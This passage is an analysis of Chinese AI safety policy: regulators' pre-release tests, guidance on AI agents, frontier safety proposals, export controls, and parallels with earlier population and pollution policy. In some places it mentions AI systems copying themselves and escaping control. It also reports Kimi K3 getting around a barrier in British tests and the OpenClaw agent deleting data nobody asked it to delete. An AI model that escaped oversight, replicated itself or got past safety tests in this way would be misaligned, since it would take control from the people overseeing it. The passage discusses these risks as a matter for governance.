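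| March 2026 | Li Meng | Chinese newspaper, then English excerpts | AI surpassing human capabilities |
| 10 September 2026 | Global Times | Chinese; general readers | Destruction of humanity, as an American warning |
| 13 September 2026 | Chen Yixin | Chinese; regulators and officials | Hostile use of AI, with no mention of extinction |
| November 2026 | *Qiushi* | Chinese; Party officials | Threat to human survival |

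### Nobody asks China to stop first

None of these people asks China to slow its research even if other countries don't slow theirs. Zeng and Huang come closest, because both signed the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause on models more powerful than GPT-4. But American companies were well ahead at the time, so the pause would have slowed them more than Chinese laboratories and might have helped those laboratories catch up.

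When an interviewer asked Huang in mid-2025 whether pushing for both capability and safety was contradictory, he answered that one shouldn't blunt a spear for being too sharp but should build stronger shields. The image draws on the Chinese word for "contradiction", which is literally "spear-shield". He gave no sign of regretting his signature. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* notes that his academy has not been a major producer of safety research, which suggests that safety is getting less attention than capability.

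Chinese scientists find joint limits easier to support, because agreeing to them doesn't require anyone to say that China should fall behind. In March 2024, Yao and other Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing and agreed on red lines that AI development should not cross. Zhang Peng, chief executive of the Chinese AI company Zhipu, also signed the agreement.

Many Americans also refuse to slow down alone. Anthropic's chief executive argued that the United States could slow only as far as its lead over China allowed. But the AI company employees who spoke out in July 2026 asked the US government for rules to slow AI development. None of the Chinese scientists and officials discussed here has publicly asked Beijing for similar rules, though some influential advisers privately told Zhuang and Sheehan they were interested in a slower pace.

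### Silence, fear and disbelief

Sheehan's history of the Chinese debate up to 2024 contains no case of the authorities punishing or censoring a scientist for warning about AI catastrophe. He wasn't investigating censorship, though, and outsiders rarely learn when an editor rejects an article.

The careers of those who spoke are better evidence. Huang signed the pause letter and still chairs his academy. Zeng, Yao and Xue, who all warned of extinction in 2023, have leading roles in an association that represents China abroad. But these are eminent men with titles and foreign friends. A young engineer at a company with adoption targets might get a very different response to the same remarks.

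*What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* gives a plausible account of the limits on what experts can say. Sensible experts avoid contradicting Party guidelines, and some repeat messages that officials have told them to promote. Experts can speak fairly freely about their own subject when the leaders haven't reached a clear view on it, as has been the case with the danger of AI. But if the leadership announced that China would never slow down, scientists who now discuss the pace of AI development in private would have a stronger reason not to discuss it in public.

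Officials' silence is hard to interpret because self-censorship and disbelief look the same from outside. If 20 officials in 100 fear human extinction from AI but 19 of them keep quiet, an observer hears one warning, just as if only one official were afraid and felt free to say so.

There is considerable evidence of disbelief in China about general AI and superintelligence. The Wire China reported early in Trump's second term that most of China's influential policy advisers did not expect general AI soon. AI has advanced a great deal since, and Chinese developers now talk openly about systems that improve themselves. Zhipu, for example, wants its next model to be "fully self-training". Yet jacquesthibs thinks Chinese companies have begun to take general AI seriously, but not yet superintelligence.

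Others may believe powerful AI is possible but trust the state to contain it. In The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026), Lily Kuo suggests that Beijing could respond to a rogue system by shutting it down, cutting off the internet and detaining those responsible. An official who thinks this would work has no need to censor himself. But a shutdown might not stop the self-copying AI that TC260 described.

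Chinese experts can criticise AI in public. In *PRC Elites Voice AI-Skepticism*, Fu (2025) found people in the media, universities and policy circles who doubted AI's economic promise and worried about jobs and safety, despite the State Council's instructions to build a social consensus in favour of the technology. This makes a general ban on pessimism unlikely. However, as Sheehan writes in *China is getting worried about AI & jobs*, the Party has started to worry about public anxiety over losing jobs to AI. It might react similarly if fear of extinction spread from scientists to the public, and its motive would be to preserve social stability rather than to defend Marxist doctrine.

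The *Qiushi* essay may help outsiders tell whether officials have kept quiet about human survival out of fear or because they don't believe AI threatens it. Those who had been afraid to mention it now have an authoritative text to cite, so more of them should start to do so. If hardly any do, disbelief becomes the more likely explanation. If many suddenly do, their beliefs would be harder to judge, since officials also repeat what *Qiushi* prints when they don't believe it.

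## Whether the safety language has changed rules and practice

Regulators who acted on *Qiushi*'s warning about human survival would sometimes have to hold back a finished AI model, which would cost its developer money and make the State Council's adoption targets harder to meet.

Chinese regulators have introduced many AI rules, and Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, thinks they did so without dramatically slowing innovation. The early rules protected the Party's control of information online. Regulators have since used the same methods to label AI-generated content, restrict companion chatbots and, most recently, supervise AI agents.

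### What a model must pass before release

The main binding rules are the CAC's Interim Measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023. Companies whose models could influence public opinion or "mobilise" society must register them and pass a security assessment before offering them to the public. They have to show that a model upholds core socialist values, doesn't discriminate, respects people's rights and fair commercial practice, and is adequately transparent and reliable.

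An older system for filing recommendation algorithms with regulators applies to the same kinds of service. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, companies that don't comply risk fines, suspension of their business and, in the worst case, criminal liability. Regulators had approved thousands of these filings by October 2025.

A national standard of April 2025 sets out how generative models are assessed. It is officially only "recommended", but Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* that companies must pass it in practice. A company first documents that its training data and data labelling comply with the rules, and that it has a plan for monitoring the model in use. It then tests the model for the 31 risks that Colville examined. These concern content, discrimination, commercial fairness, individual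 rights and reliability, so a model that could copy itself to another server might pass every test.

TC260 had considered going further in a February 2024 draft, where it told developers to "pay close attention to the long-term risks" of generative AI and mentioned self-replication, malware, and biological and chemical weapons. The 2025 standard has no tests for such capabilities, and Zhang and colleagues cite the draft passage as a precedent for adding them.

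Better tests would still leave a gap, because a company needs approval only when it offers a model to the public. It could train a much more powerful model and use it only for its own research. That model would not influence public opinion, but it could still escape.

### From guidance to obligation

Most of the measures that do bear on loss of control are guidance, or bind officials rather than companies.

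| Measure | Date | Legal force | What bears on loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim Measures on generative AI | In force August 2023 | Binding on companies | Assessment before public release, mostly of content |
| National Emergency Response Plan | February 2025 | Party and government plan | AI incidents listed with earthquakes and infectious diseases |
| TC260's second safety framework | September 2025 | Non-binding | Circuit breakers and regular tests |
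| TC260's emergency guidelines for generative AI | September 2025 | Non-binding | Real-time monitoring and planned responses |
| Cybersecurity Law, Article 20 | In force January 2026 | Law without detailed duties | State supervision and risk prevention |
| Guidelines on AI agents | May 2026 | Joint guidelines from regulators | Means to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour |

Chinese guidance often becomes binding later, and Sheehan and Singer expect this to happen much faster with TC260's framework than with its American equivalent. Four months after the framework's first version, the committee published a draft roadmap of the standards needed to put it into effect. Ten days after the second version, it invited organisations to help turn its scheme for grading AI risks into a formal standard. But the standards that had taken effect by October 2025 were about labelling AI-generated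 content, an established concern of the Party.

The Central Committee and the State Council jointly issued the National Emergency Response Plan. Zhang and colleagues infer from its list of hazards that the authorities are seriously considering catastrophic risks from AI. The inference is reasonable, but the list also includes network data security, where incidents rarely kill anyone. Zhang and colleagues also define a catastrophe as an event with at least dozens of casualties or billions of dollars in damage, which is far short of human extinction.

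TC260's emergency guidelines set out what companies should do before, during and after an incident. They cover ten kinds of incident, including model tampering and cyberattacks that use AI, at four levels of severity. The committee took the ten kinds from a 2023 standard on cybersecurity incidents.

Article 20 of the Cybersecurity Law requires the state to support AI innovation while strengthening ethical governance, risk prevention and supervision. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* notes that the article contains no detailed obligations for companies, though regulators can now cite a statute when they write such obligations.

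The guidelines on agents come closest to addressing loss of control. According to AsiaOne, the CAC and other regulators want developers to improve their ability to discover, intervene in, block and recover from improper behaviour by an agent. They also want users to keep the final decision over what an agent does on its own. The regulators list "operational loss of control" as a security risk, alongside data poisoning, manipulated algorithms and system vulnerabilities. Given the other risks listed, the phrase probably refers to an agent that misbehaves while carrying out its tasks, not one that seeks power, but a reliable way to block an agent would help in both cases.

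A developer can easily claim to have improved its ability to block an agent, whereas the 2025 standard for chatbots sets numerical thresholds that a model must meet. The user's authority to make the final decision may also mean little in practice, because someone whose agent takes hundreds of actions an hour will probably stop checking them and then won't know when to overrule it.

### The AI law

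A general AI law could turn some of this guidance into legal duties. The State Council's legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 said a draft AI law would be submitted to the national legislature. Law professor Zhang Linghan pointed out in a commentary quoted by Geopolitechs that the 2025 plan replaced this with a vaguer promise of legislation for AI's "sound development".

The government's plans for AI legislation became more definite during 2026. In March the justice minister promised faster research on it. By May the State Council intended to speed up comprehensive legislation itself, according to MLex's *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda* (2026). On 3 November Wang Ruomeng, an official at the state planning agency, promised to speed up a "basic and comprehensive" law, along with safety standards covering the whole life of an AI system. Caixin, a Chinese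 business news outlet, added that the country still had no unified national law on AI.

Three days later, the legislature ratified the agreement founding WAICO. People's Daily Online's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reports that the legislature also passed a law on activities in Antarctica at that session. China approved an international AI organisation before it had a general AI law at home. This fits the idea that the safety language is largely for foreigners, although an agreement to found an organisation gives ministries less to argue about than a law that regulates an industry.

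A general AI law would not necessarily address loss of control. One academic proposal from the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences would at least require companies to assess the risks of their models before and during deployment and have a system for managing those risks.

### A proposal to test for dangerous capabilities

Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, who work at Chinese, British and American universities, released their study in November 2025 and updated it for a conference in June 2026. They examined whether "frontier safety policies" could work in China. A developer with such a policy commits to test its models for dangerous capabilities and to take specified precautions if a model crosses a threshold. For example, the developer might promise to keep a model off the internet if tests showed the model could copy itself.

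One study compared China's regulations, standards and industry pledges with the European Union's code of practice and with laws in California and New York. It then matched the parts of a frontier safety policy to the four phases of China's Emergency Response Law: prevention and preparedness, monitoring and early warning, response and rescue, and recovery and reconstruction. Such policies fit the first two phases well. Thresholds and planned precautions are a form of preparation, and regular tests can serve as early warning, as seismic monitoring does for earthquakes.

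The study found that China's existing measures mainly target harmful content and security problems, while catastrophic risk appears in non-binding documents. It therefore proposes that regulators approve a model only if its developer has a frontier safety policy and the model passes tests for dangerous capabilities. Regulators could use tests the Shanghai AI Laboratory has already developed. Cloud companies could also monitor their computers for signs of an AI copying itself.

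The proposal is practical because China already has the registration system and would only need to add to it. It would also suit officials who have been told to prepare for the worst. But, as the study acknowledges, capability tests work best for dangers that people anticipate, and companies that test their own models may hide bad results. Approval at release would also come too late to stop a model that escaped during training, unless the policies covered models in development as well.

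Voluntary policies have proved fragile elsewhere. Anthropic published the first such policy in 2023, but in February 2026 it dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate, citing collective action problems. Zhang and colleagues take this as a reason to make such policies compulsory.

### What Chinese developers publish

In Seoul in May 2024, three Chinese companies (Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI) joined 17 others in promising to publish safety frameworks. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below a set threshold. By December 2025, twelve of the twenty signatories had published a framework. The eight that hadn't were the three Chinese companies and five from other countries.

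Many more companies have signed domestic pledges. In July 2025, five new companies signed an updated version of the pledge that Colville criticised. The pledge now mentions the abuse of AI "in frontier fields". But a survey by Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, found that only three of 13 Chinese developers had published results of risk evaluations.

Companies may test more than they publish. DeepSeek reportedly tested its models for the ability to replicate themselves and carry out cyberattacks, but didn't disclose the results. Unpublished tests are still useful because the company can act on what it finds, but outsiders can't check whether it has.

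Research bodies have been more open. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a risk framework that covers loss of control, biological threats and cyberattacks. It sets "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" that a model must not cross. Crossing a red line could lead a developer to restrict the model's release or stop developing it. In November 2025 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, the state think tank that wrote of a "safety core", reported on 15 code-writing models from Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen family. It rated two as high risk. One of its concerns was how often people without expertise could get a model to produce complete attack code.

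Spending on safety is harder to trace than spending on AI. According to an October 2026 Caixin headline, a national AI fund of 60 billion yuan had already invested in a batch of projects. None of the measures in the table sets a budget for safety research or requires companies to spend the 10% that Zhang Yaqin proposed in 2024. Sheehan describes technical research on frontier safety as a relatively new field in China.

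### Limits on open models

A government that feared losing control of AI would have good reason to restrict open models, because nobody can recall them once they are released. In the summer of 2026, Beijing seemed to be considering such restrictions. The commerce ministry had talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about limiting overseas access to the most advanced models, both open and closed, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). At a roundtable in May, legal experts had already proposed a tiered system. Developers of basic open-source tools would only have to file them, more advanced technology would need a security review, and the most sensitive frontier models would stay unreleased or inside China. A journal of the Supreme People's Court published a summary.

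But the officials at the commerce ministry's meetings also discussed punishing leaks and theft of AI technology under national security law, and restricting who could fund AI start-ups. In April the state planning agency had ordered Meta to undo its $2 billion purchase of Manus, a start-up with Chinese founders. These steps protect Chinese know-how and wouldn't make any model less likely to escape. Arcesati wrote in DigiChina's July forum that it was unclear whether the talk of restrictions came from concern about misaligned AI or about technology leaks.

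On 16 October, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the country's list of banned and restricted exports, in the official announcement *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026). The public had until 15 November to comment on the draft, but exporters had to start registering transfers at once. Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) reports that the restrictions would cover models with more than 2 trillion parameters, the numerical values a model learns in training.

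A commerce ministry spokesperson told Xinhua that the controls would help keep AI "always under human control" and spoke of working with other countries on the risk of losing control of it. The exceptions don't fit that purpose. Chinese companies could still offer their largest models abroad through apps and online services. Technology that is already open source would be exempt. A company that wanted to open-source a restricted model would get a licence automatically, which officials would be unlikely to allow if they thought the model might escape human control.

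Within a week, DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration to release models openly and license them overseas, according to a state-media account cited in ChinaTechNews.com's *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026).

Protecting know-how explains more of the draft. Exporters have to register when they sell technology to foreigners, license it for use abroad or come under foreign ownership. Analysts in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) justified the list as a way to stop core technologies from leaving the country. The automatic licences don't fit this explanation well either, because open release gives foreign competitors a finished model for free. Still, the weights don't reveal everything about how a company trained the model, and Beijing may think worldwide use is worth the loss.

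Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, explains that open models benefit China by putting its technology into workflows around the world, attracting investors and staff to start-ups, and undercutting expensive American products. They also help companies that don't have enough chips to serve their users and train new models at the same time. Since Beijing could stop these releases, Webster concludes that officials didn't consider the risks of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 unacceptable. He doubts that fear of dissidents using open models would change their minds, since the state already watches the Chinese internet closely, but he thinks a cyber threat to Chinese interests might.

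The October draft would ban the export of AI technology for generating and mutating malicious code, and restrict the export of AI tools that help find software vulnerabilities. Both measures address the danger of people misusing AI, which the state security minister had put near the top of his list a month earlier.

### The search for a model that regulators held back

No clear case is publicly known in which officials delayed a release, restricted a model or lowered an adoption target because they feared losing control of AI. Such a case would be the best evidence that this fear had changed practice.

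The restrictions on OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, come closest to showing that the safety language has changed practice. The agent spread quickly through Chinese technology companies and local governments early in 2026, and in March central regulators restricted its use in state-owned enterprises and government agencies. China's computer emergency response centre had warned that the agent might misunderstand its instructions and delete emails or "core production data". The industry ministry's vulnerability database flagged its autonomous decisions and its ability to call on outside systems.

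The official reason for the restrictions was data security, but an agent that deletes files nobody asked it to delete is also out of control by Li Qiang's broad definition. Regulators accepted slower adoption in state bodies while the State Council was trying to put agents almost everywhere. This is a counterexample, though a limited one, to the idea that officials accept only precautions that require no sacrifice. Regulators acted after OpenClaw was already in wide use, they restricted one product in one part of the economy, and nobody thought it could threaten human survival.

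No Chinese regulator is known to have acted against Kimi K3 after it got around a barrier in British tests in August. By then Moonshot had released the weights, so a recall would have been impossible.

Outsiders might not hear about a stronger case, because a regulator can hold up a model during registration without announcing a reason, and the company has little to gain by complaining. The United States offers no clear example either. In June 2026 Washington ordered Anthropic to keep its Fable and Mythos models from foreign nationals, and the company had to switch them off for everyone. American officials were worried that foreign military intelligence would misuse AI, not that the models would escape.

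### What each view can claim

The state regulated content much faster than it has regulated loss of control, which is a strong argument for the view that AI is too important to fear. Binding rules for chatbots took effect within nine months of ChatGPT's release. In September 2024, TC260 described the possibility of an AI seizing control from humans, but more than two years later companies still don't have to test for this before releasing a model. Sheehan and Singer conclude that China gives more weight to development than to risk "in both rhetoric and practice".

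The delay is partly due to the difficulty of measuring the risk. A regulator can list banned topics and count how often a chatbot discusses them, but nobody has an equally simple test for whether a model would resist its operators. Sheehan and Singer say that measuring AI safety is an immature field everywhere, and that China's evaluations of frontier risks lag behind America's. This difficulty justifies less of the delay as tests improve. The Shanghai AI Laboratory published its evaluations in July 2025, and regulators could at least have required companies to run them and report the results.

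The emergency plan, TC260's roadmap and the guidelines on agents support the view that the doctrine has a place for catastrophic risk. Officials wrote these mainly for Chinese ministries and companies, so the safety language is more than diplomacy. Sheehan and Singer think the growing technical detail may be adding substance to language that used to be mostly symbolic. But the state doesn't yet require developers to look for worst-case risks, which should be part of preparing for them.

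If ideology has little influence, China's rules should depend on its circumstances. The progress towards an AI law in 2026, when Chinese models were near the frontier, fits this view. But the State Council dropped the draft law from its 2025 plan just after DeepSeek had made the leaders more confident, and on this view greater confidence should have led to more regulation. The export controls fit better, since they deal with rivalry between states and the spokesperson justified them in the language of human control.

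It is not yet clear whether real obligations will follow as Chinese models improve, as Lu's version of this view holds. In July she described the requirements on foundation models as "modest". In the same DigiChina forum, Schaefer expected more capability testing before release and stricter limits on what companies may publish. The automatic licences of October made publication easier instead, so the AI law is now the most likely place for regulators to make such tests compulsory.

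## How the Party dealt with earlier warnings about population and pollution

Long before AI, China's leaders faced warnings that the country would have more people than its economy could support and that socialist factories could poison the public. Both warnings seemed to contradict Marxism. The Party rejected them at first and acted on them later, so its doctrine can change, though it changed slowly in these cases. The population policies that followed did a great deal of harm, and the pollution policies did too little good.

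### Ma Yinchu and the charge of Malthusianism

The English economist Thomas Malthus argued in 1798 that population tends to grow faster than the food supply. Marxists thought this argument excused capitalism by blaming poverty on the number of poor people instead of on exploitation. In September 1949, a few weeks before he founded the People's Republic, Mao wrote that China could cope even if its population multiplied many times, because "the solution is production". Whyte, Wang and Cai (2015), in *Challenging Myths About China's One-Child Policy*, quote him but think he was more practical than the quotation suggests.

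The census results of 1954 led some Party leaders to doubt that they could keep their promise to end hunger, according to White (2016), in *China's Population Policy in Historical Context*. In a February 1957 speech, Mao complained that people made plans for producing cloth, tables and steel but none for producing humans, and suggested a ministry of birth control. Editors cut the passage from later published versions.

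Ma Yinchu, an economist and the president of Peking University, made a similar case in the *People's Daily* that July, calling for late marriage and contraception. Spengler recounts that between 1958 and 1960 Ma's critics accused him of doubting the potential of the socialist economy and called him a Malthusian. Ma said he would "go to battle with bare hands" rather than yield, Time reported. He lost the presidency in January 1960.

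Guo, Yi and Zhang (2026), in *From Birth Control to Pronatalism*, write that Mao opposed Ma Yinchu's assessment and that Ma was forced to resign. Whyte and colleagues, however, write that Ma had largely echoed Mao, that nobody condemned him as a "rightist", and that he was already 78 when he left. They add that the government expanded voluntary birth control again in the early 1960s, so Ma's departure did not end birth control for a generation.

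They are probably right that Marxist theory alone didn't silence Ma, since Mao had said much the same thing. But the politics changed in 1958, when Mao launched the Great Leap Forward, an attempt to industrialise in one huge push, and told the Politburo that a population of over a billion would be no problem. Anyone who still worried about feeding so many people now seemed to doubt the Leap. The Leap ended in a famine that White thinks caused around 50 million excess deaths, towards the top of scholars' estimates.

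### From birth control to "birth planning"

White explains that supporters of birth control first used translations of Western terms such as "family planning", then deliberately switched to a safer term, "birth planning" (*jihua shengyu*), which made the subject part of socialist economic planning. The state could then set quotas for births as it did for grain and steel, without anyone having to concede that Malthus was right. White thinks the new term helped the programme survive the Cultural Revolution.

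In 1971 the State Council set targets for slower population growth. The campaign that followed, "later, longer, fewer", called for later marriage, longer gaps between births and fewer children. Some factories gave out birth quotas, and local birth-planning workers kept records of women's menstrual cycles and harassed those with unauthorised pregnancies until they had abortions. The average number of births per woman fell from about six in 1970 to under three in 1978. Guo and colleagues cite one estimate that the campaign caused half the decline and another that it caused about 30%.

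In June 1972, at the UN environment conference in Stockholm, Chinese delegates objected to a draft declaration that seemed to blame population growth for poverty and environmental damage. According to Li Lailai, who has studied the conference's archives, in Dialogue Earth's *1972*, they got a saying of Mao's added: "Of all things in the world, people are the most precious". The Party was still rejecting Malthus abroad while it limited births at home, so the declaration was a misleading guide to China's own population policy.

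### Song Jian's projections

After Mao's death in 1976, Deng's government set a goal of $1,000 in output per person by 2000. According to White, a group of leading scientists concluded that China could meet this goal only if its population stayed below 1.2 billion. An output of $1.2 trillion would be $1,000 per person with 1.2 billion people, but only $800 with 1.5 billion. Children born after 1980 would be at most 20 in 2000, so most of them would add to the population without yet adding much to output.

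The best-known of these scientists was Song Jian, a missile expert trained in Moscow in cybernetics, the study of how to control systems. The anthropologist Susan Greenhalgh has written the most influential account of his role. *Science, Modernity, and the Making of China's One-Child Policy* (Greenhalgh 2003) traces the policy's core ideas to Western science rather than communism. *Missile Science, Population Science* (Greenhalgh 2005) describes how Song adapted the work of the Club of Rome, which had warned in 1972 that the world would run short of resources. Song had also met a Dutch mathematician, Geert Jan Olsder, who was applying similar ideas to birth rates.

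Song treated population like a missile that an engineer steers toward a target. The size of the population was the course, and births per woman was the control used to adjust it. Greenhalgh told Marketplace (2010) that Song's formulas were identical to those for missiles and only the inputs changed.

Song calculated that with three births per woman, China would have 4.26 billion people by 2080, according to a news report reposted by Wenxuecity (2024). A rough check gives nearly the same answer. A population replaces itself at about 2.1 births per woman, so at three births, each generation is about 1.4 times the size of the last. Over four generations, about a century, a billion people would grow to a little over four billion. But Chinese women were already having fewer than three children each, so the population was no longer on course to grow that much.

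At a conference in Chengdu in 1979, Liang Zhongtang objected that rural families could not accept a limit of one child. Liang taught at a provincial Party school and had originally hoped to teach Marxism there, according to Sixth Tone's *Pioneer of Two-Child Policy Ignored for Three Decades*. He lost the argument to Song, a missile scientist. Liang told Marketplace (2010) that Song could calculate a hundred years of population figures within an hour, when hardly anyone had a computer. Deng had recently called science "the key" to modernisation, and Song's equations looked more scientific than an argument about village life.

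Few people could check Song's figures. The Red Guards had persecuted social scientists, while scientists doing military work had some protection. Spengler adds that the social science of population had disappeared as an academic discipline when Ma fell. By punishing Ma for worrying about population, the Party had weakened the field that might have stopped it from overreacting twenty years later.

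Greenhalgh's critics think she gives Song too much credit. The archived encyclopedia article *One-child policy* reports that central officials decided to promote a one-child limit in 1979, before they knew of Song's work, and quotes scholars who say the idea came from Party leaders. Whyte and colleagues find that leaders were already considering it in 1978. If so, Song gave them a scientific justification for a policy they already wanted. He could still have made the limit stricter and harder to oppose, but his success doesn't show that a scientist with alarming projections can persuade unwilling leaders.

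### What happened once the Party was convinced

In September 1980 the Central Committee published an open letter asking all Party members to have only one child. It warned that a population of 1.5 billion would keep China poor for another generation. The Party now admitted that it had been wrong to delay controlling births after 1949, though it did not blame Marxism for the mistake.

Enforcement was brutal. In 1983, China carried out 14.4 million abortions and 20.7 million sterilisations. White describes officials forcing women onto trucks and, to meet quotas, sterilising women who were already using contraception reliably. Some families killed or abandoned baby girls to try again for a son. In 1984 the leadership allowed many rural couples a second child if the first was a girl, but in 1991 it tightened enforcement again and made officials' careers depend on birth targets.

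Much of this suffering was unnecessary even by the Party's own standards. Whyte and colleagues note that births per woman fluctuated through most of the 1980s and only began a sustained fall near the end of the decade. They think China could have reduced births further with a two-child limit and longer gaps between births. The leadership kept the one-child rule for about 35 years. By 2022 births had fallen below 10 million a year, and since 2025 the government has paid childcare subsidies to encourage more.

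### "An incurable disease of capitalism"

In 1972 workers at a Beijing petrochemical plant published an article calling pollution "an incurable disease of capitalism". They argued that capitalists won't clean up waste because there is no profit in it, whereas a socialist state can plan production for everyone's benefit. Yuan's argument that socialism removes the danger of AI has the same structure.

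But the plant had its own pollution problem, and Premier Zhou Enlai had been asking its workers to fix it. Spivey (2023), in *Pollution Revolution*, a history of environmental thinking under Mao, shows how Zhou made pollution "an acceptable problem for China to have". In May 1970 Zhou surprised managers of a photographic film factory by asking where its waste water went. That December he arranged for a Japanese television reporter to tell officials about the mercury poisoning at Minamata. The scientists sat with the reporter, but the ministers, afraid of being caught listening to a foreign journalist, heard the talk over a loudspeaker in the next room.

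In March 1971 Zhou called for a mass campaign against the "three wastes" (waste water, gas and solids). Writers during the campaign blamed China's pollution on pre-1949 capitalists or on Liu Shaoqi, the purged head of state, whom they accused of putting production first. They also described waste as raw material that a good socialist factory would reuse. Both arguments let them discuss pollution without blaming socialism.

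Zhou also treated pollution as an economic issue. He rejected a plan for the health ministry to lead the delegation to the Stockholm conference and gave the job to the fuel and chemicals ministry and the state planners. Most of those preparing for the conference saw pollution as a problem only of capitalism, but he told them to acknowledge China's own. Another Dialogue Earth article recounts that the delegation's leader still denounced capitalism and the United States in Stockholm. China held its first national conference on environmental protection a year later, during the Cultural Revolution.

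### Why the rivers got dirtier

The Party added environmental protection to the constitution in 1978 and passed an environmental law in 1979, but pollution got worse. Spivey gives the example of Baiyin, a copper-mining city in the north-west. In 1974 researchers took 769 samples there and found that soil irrigated with waste water contained, on average, 31 times the normal level of cadmium, a toxic metal. They called for a plan to end the pollution as soon as possible. Companies kept dumping waste into the same stream for decades, and in 2022 scientists still considered plants on abandoned farmland nearby dangerous to livestock.

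Under Xi, the Party has made the environment a much larger part of its doctrine. It calls its goal "ecological civilisation", a society in which economic growth and nature are in harmony. In 2013 Xi told the Politburo that protecting the environment means protecting the productive forces, and that improving it means developing them. An official who closes a polluting factory can therefore claim to be carrying out the Party's first task, an argument the people of Baiyin had needed forty years earlier.

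### How a danger becomes a condition of development

The table compares these cases with AI.

| Warning | Who carried it | What opened the way | Link to development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population, 1957 | Ma Yinchu | Mao's own doubts, until the Great Leap Forward | Ma's critics said he doubted the socialist economy |
| Population, 1960s and 1970s | Zhou Enlai and state planners | Famine, then rapid population growth | Births became part of the economic plan |
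| Population, 1978 to 1980 | Deng's government and Song Jian | Mao's death and a new income target | Fewer people meant more income per person |
| Pollution, 1970 to 1973 | Zhou Enlai | Poisonings in Japan and pollution at home | Waste became a raw material |
| Pollution, since 2013 | Xi | Decades of worsening pollution | The environment became a productive force |
| AI, since 2023 | Scientists, then Xi | ChatGPT and later models | Safety became a condition for AI's growth |

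Ma had no powerful protector and his warning failed, while the later warnings succeeded once a top leader took them up. AI safety is in a strong position in this respect. Xi himself has spoken of loss of control, and well-known scientists such as Zeng and Yao, unlike Ma, have kept their posts after warning of extinction.

Treating a danger as part of development also has a drawback, because officials then judge how serious it is by its effect on development. Deng's income target led to a limit on births far stricter than China needed. In Baiyin, officials tolerated the pollution as long as they valued the copper more. The argument that safety helps the AI industry grow has the same weakness, since officials' concern for safety would then depend on how much it helped growth.

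### Laruelle on governing nature and AI

Marlène Laruelle, a scholar of illiberal politics, thinks the Party now treats the environment and AI as parts of one project. Her *China's Civilizational AI Project* describes the Party's view that the conflict between technology and nature in the West is a symptom of bad political leadership, and that the conflict disappears under correct leadership. She objects that the Party has only declared that it can govern the conflict, without resolving it.

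Laruelle's second essay, *Socialism with a Robot's Face*, connects a January 2024 plan, which ties officials' careers to environmental targets, with the AI Plus opinions of 2025, which would supply the data to monitor them. The Party assumes that it misses its environmental goals mainly because it lacks information. She adds that in practice the policies are often improvised responses to an ageing population, labour shortages and industrial competition.

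Researchers had measured the cadmium in Baiyin by 1974, yet the dumping continued, which is a good reason to doubt the Party's assumption. Laruelle doesn't discuss losing control of AI, but her criticism applies to it. A leadership that believes it can govern any contradiction may conclude that monitoring and early warning are enough to keep AI safe. If officials come to rely on AI to run the monitoring, they will also find it harder to switch AI off.

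### Where the parallel with AI fails

Population growth and pollution did their damage gradually, so officials could count births or test the soil, see that a policy was failing, and try another. China waited fourteen years after Ma's article to set firm limits on population growth, and forty years or more to deal with Baiyin's stream. Many people suffered from the delays and the policies, but the country survived to correct its mistakes. It might not be able to correct a mistake that let an AI escape human control.

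The earlier remedies also let growth continue. The one-child policy burdened families, but the government expected it to make income per person grow faster. A factory can install filters and stay open. But if nobody knows how to control the next generation of AI, the remedy might be to stop building it, and the Party would give up some of the development it is trying to protect. China also did not have to worry that limiting births or cleaning a river would benefit the United States.

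An official could still argue for stopping in the Party's terms, by saying that an AI nobody controls is no use to production. But they would be asking the leadership to give up visible benefits because of a disaster that hasn't happened. Ma had the same difficulty in 1957, and the Party took up birth control in earnest only after a famine and another decade of rapid population growth.

Nuclear weapons are a closer parallel than factory pollution to a sudden AI catastrophe. Zhou did more than any other leader to make the Party face the slow harm from its factories, but he showed much less concern about nuclear technology, which China thought it needed to keep up with its rivals. In 1970, while he was pressing officials to take sewage and smoke seriously, he told them that nuclear tests "don't contaminate much" and that atomic contamination was temporary while industrial contamination was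 daily. China had its own nuclear weapons programme by then, so he had a reason to play down the danger. He was also comparing kinds of pollution, not predicting the effects of a nuclear war.
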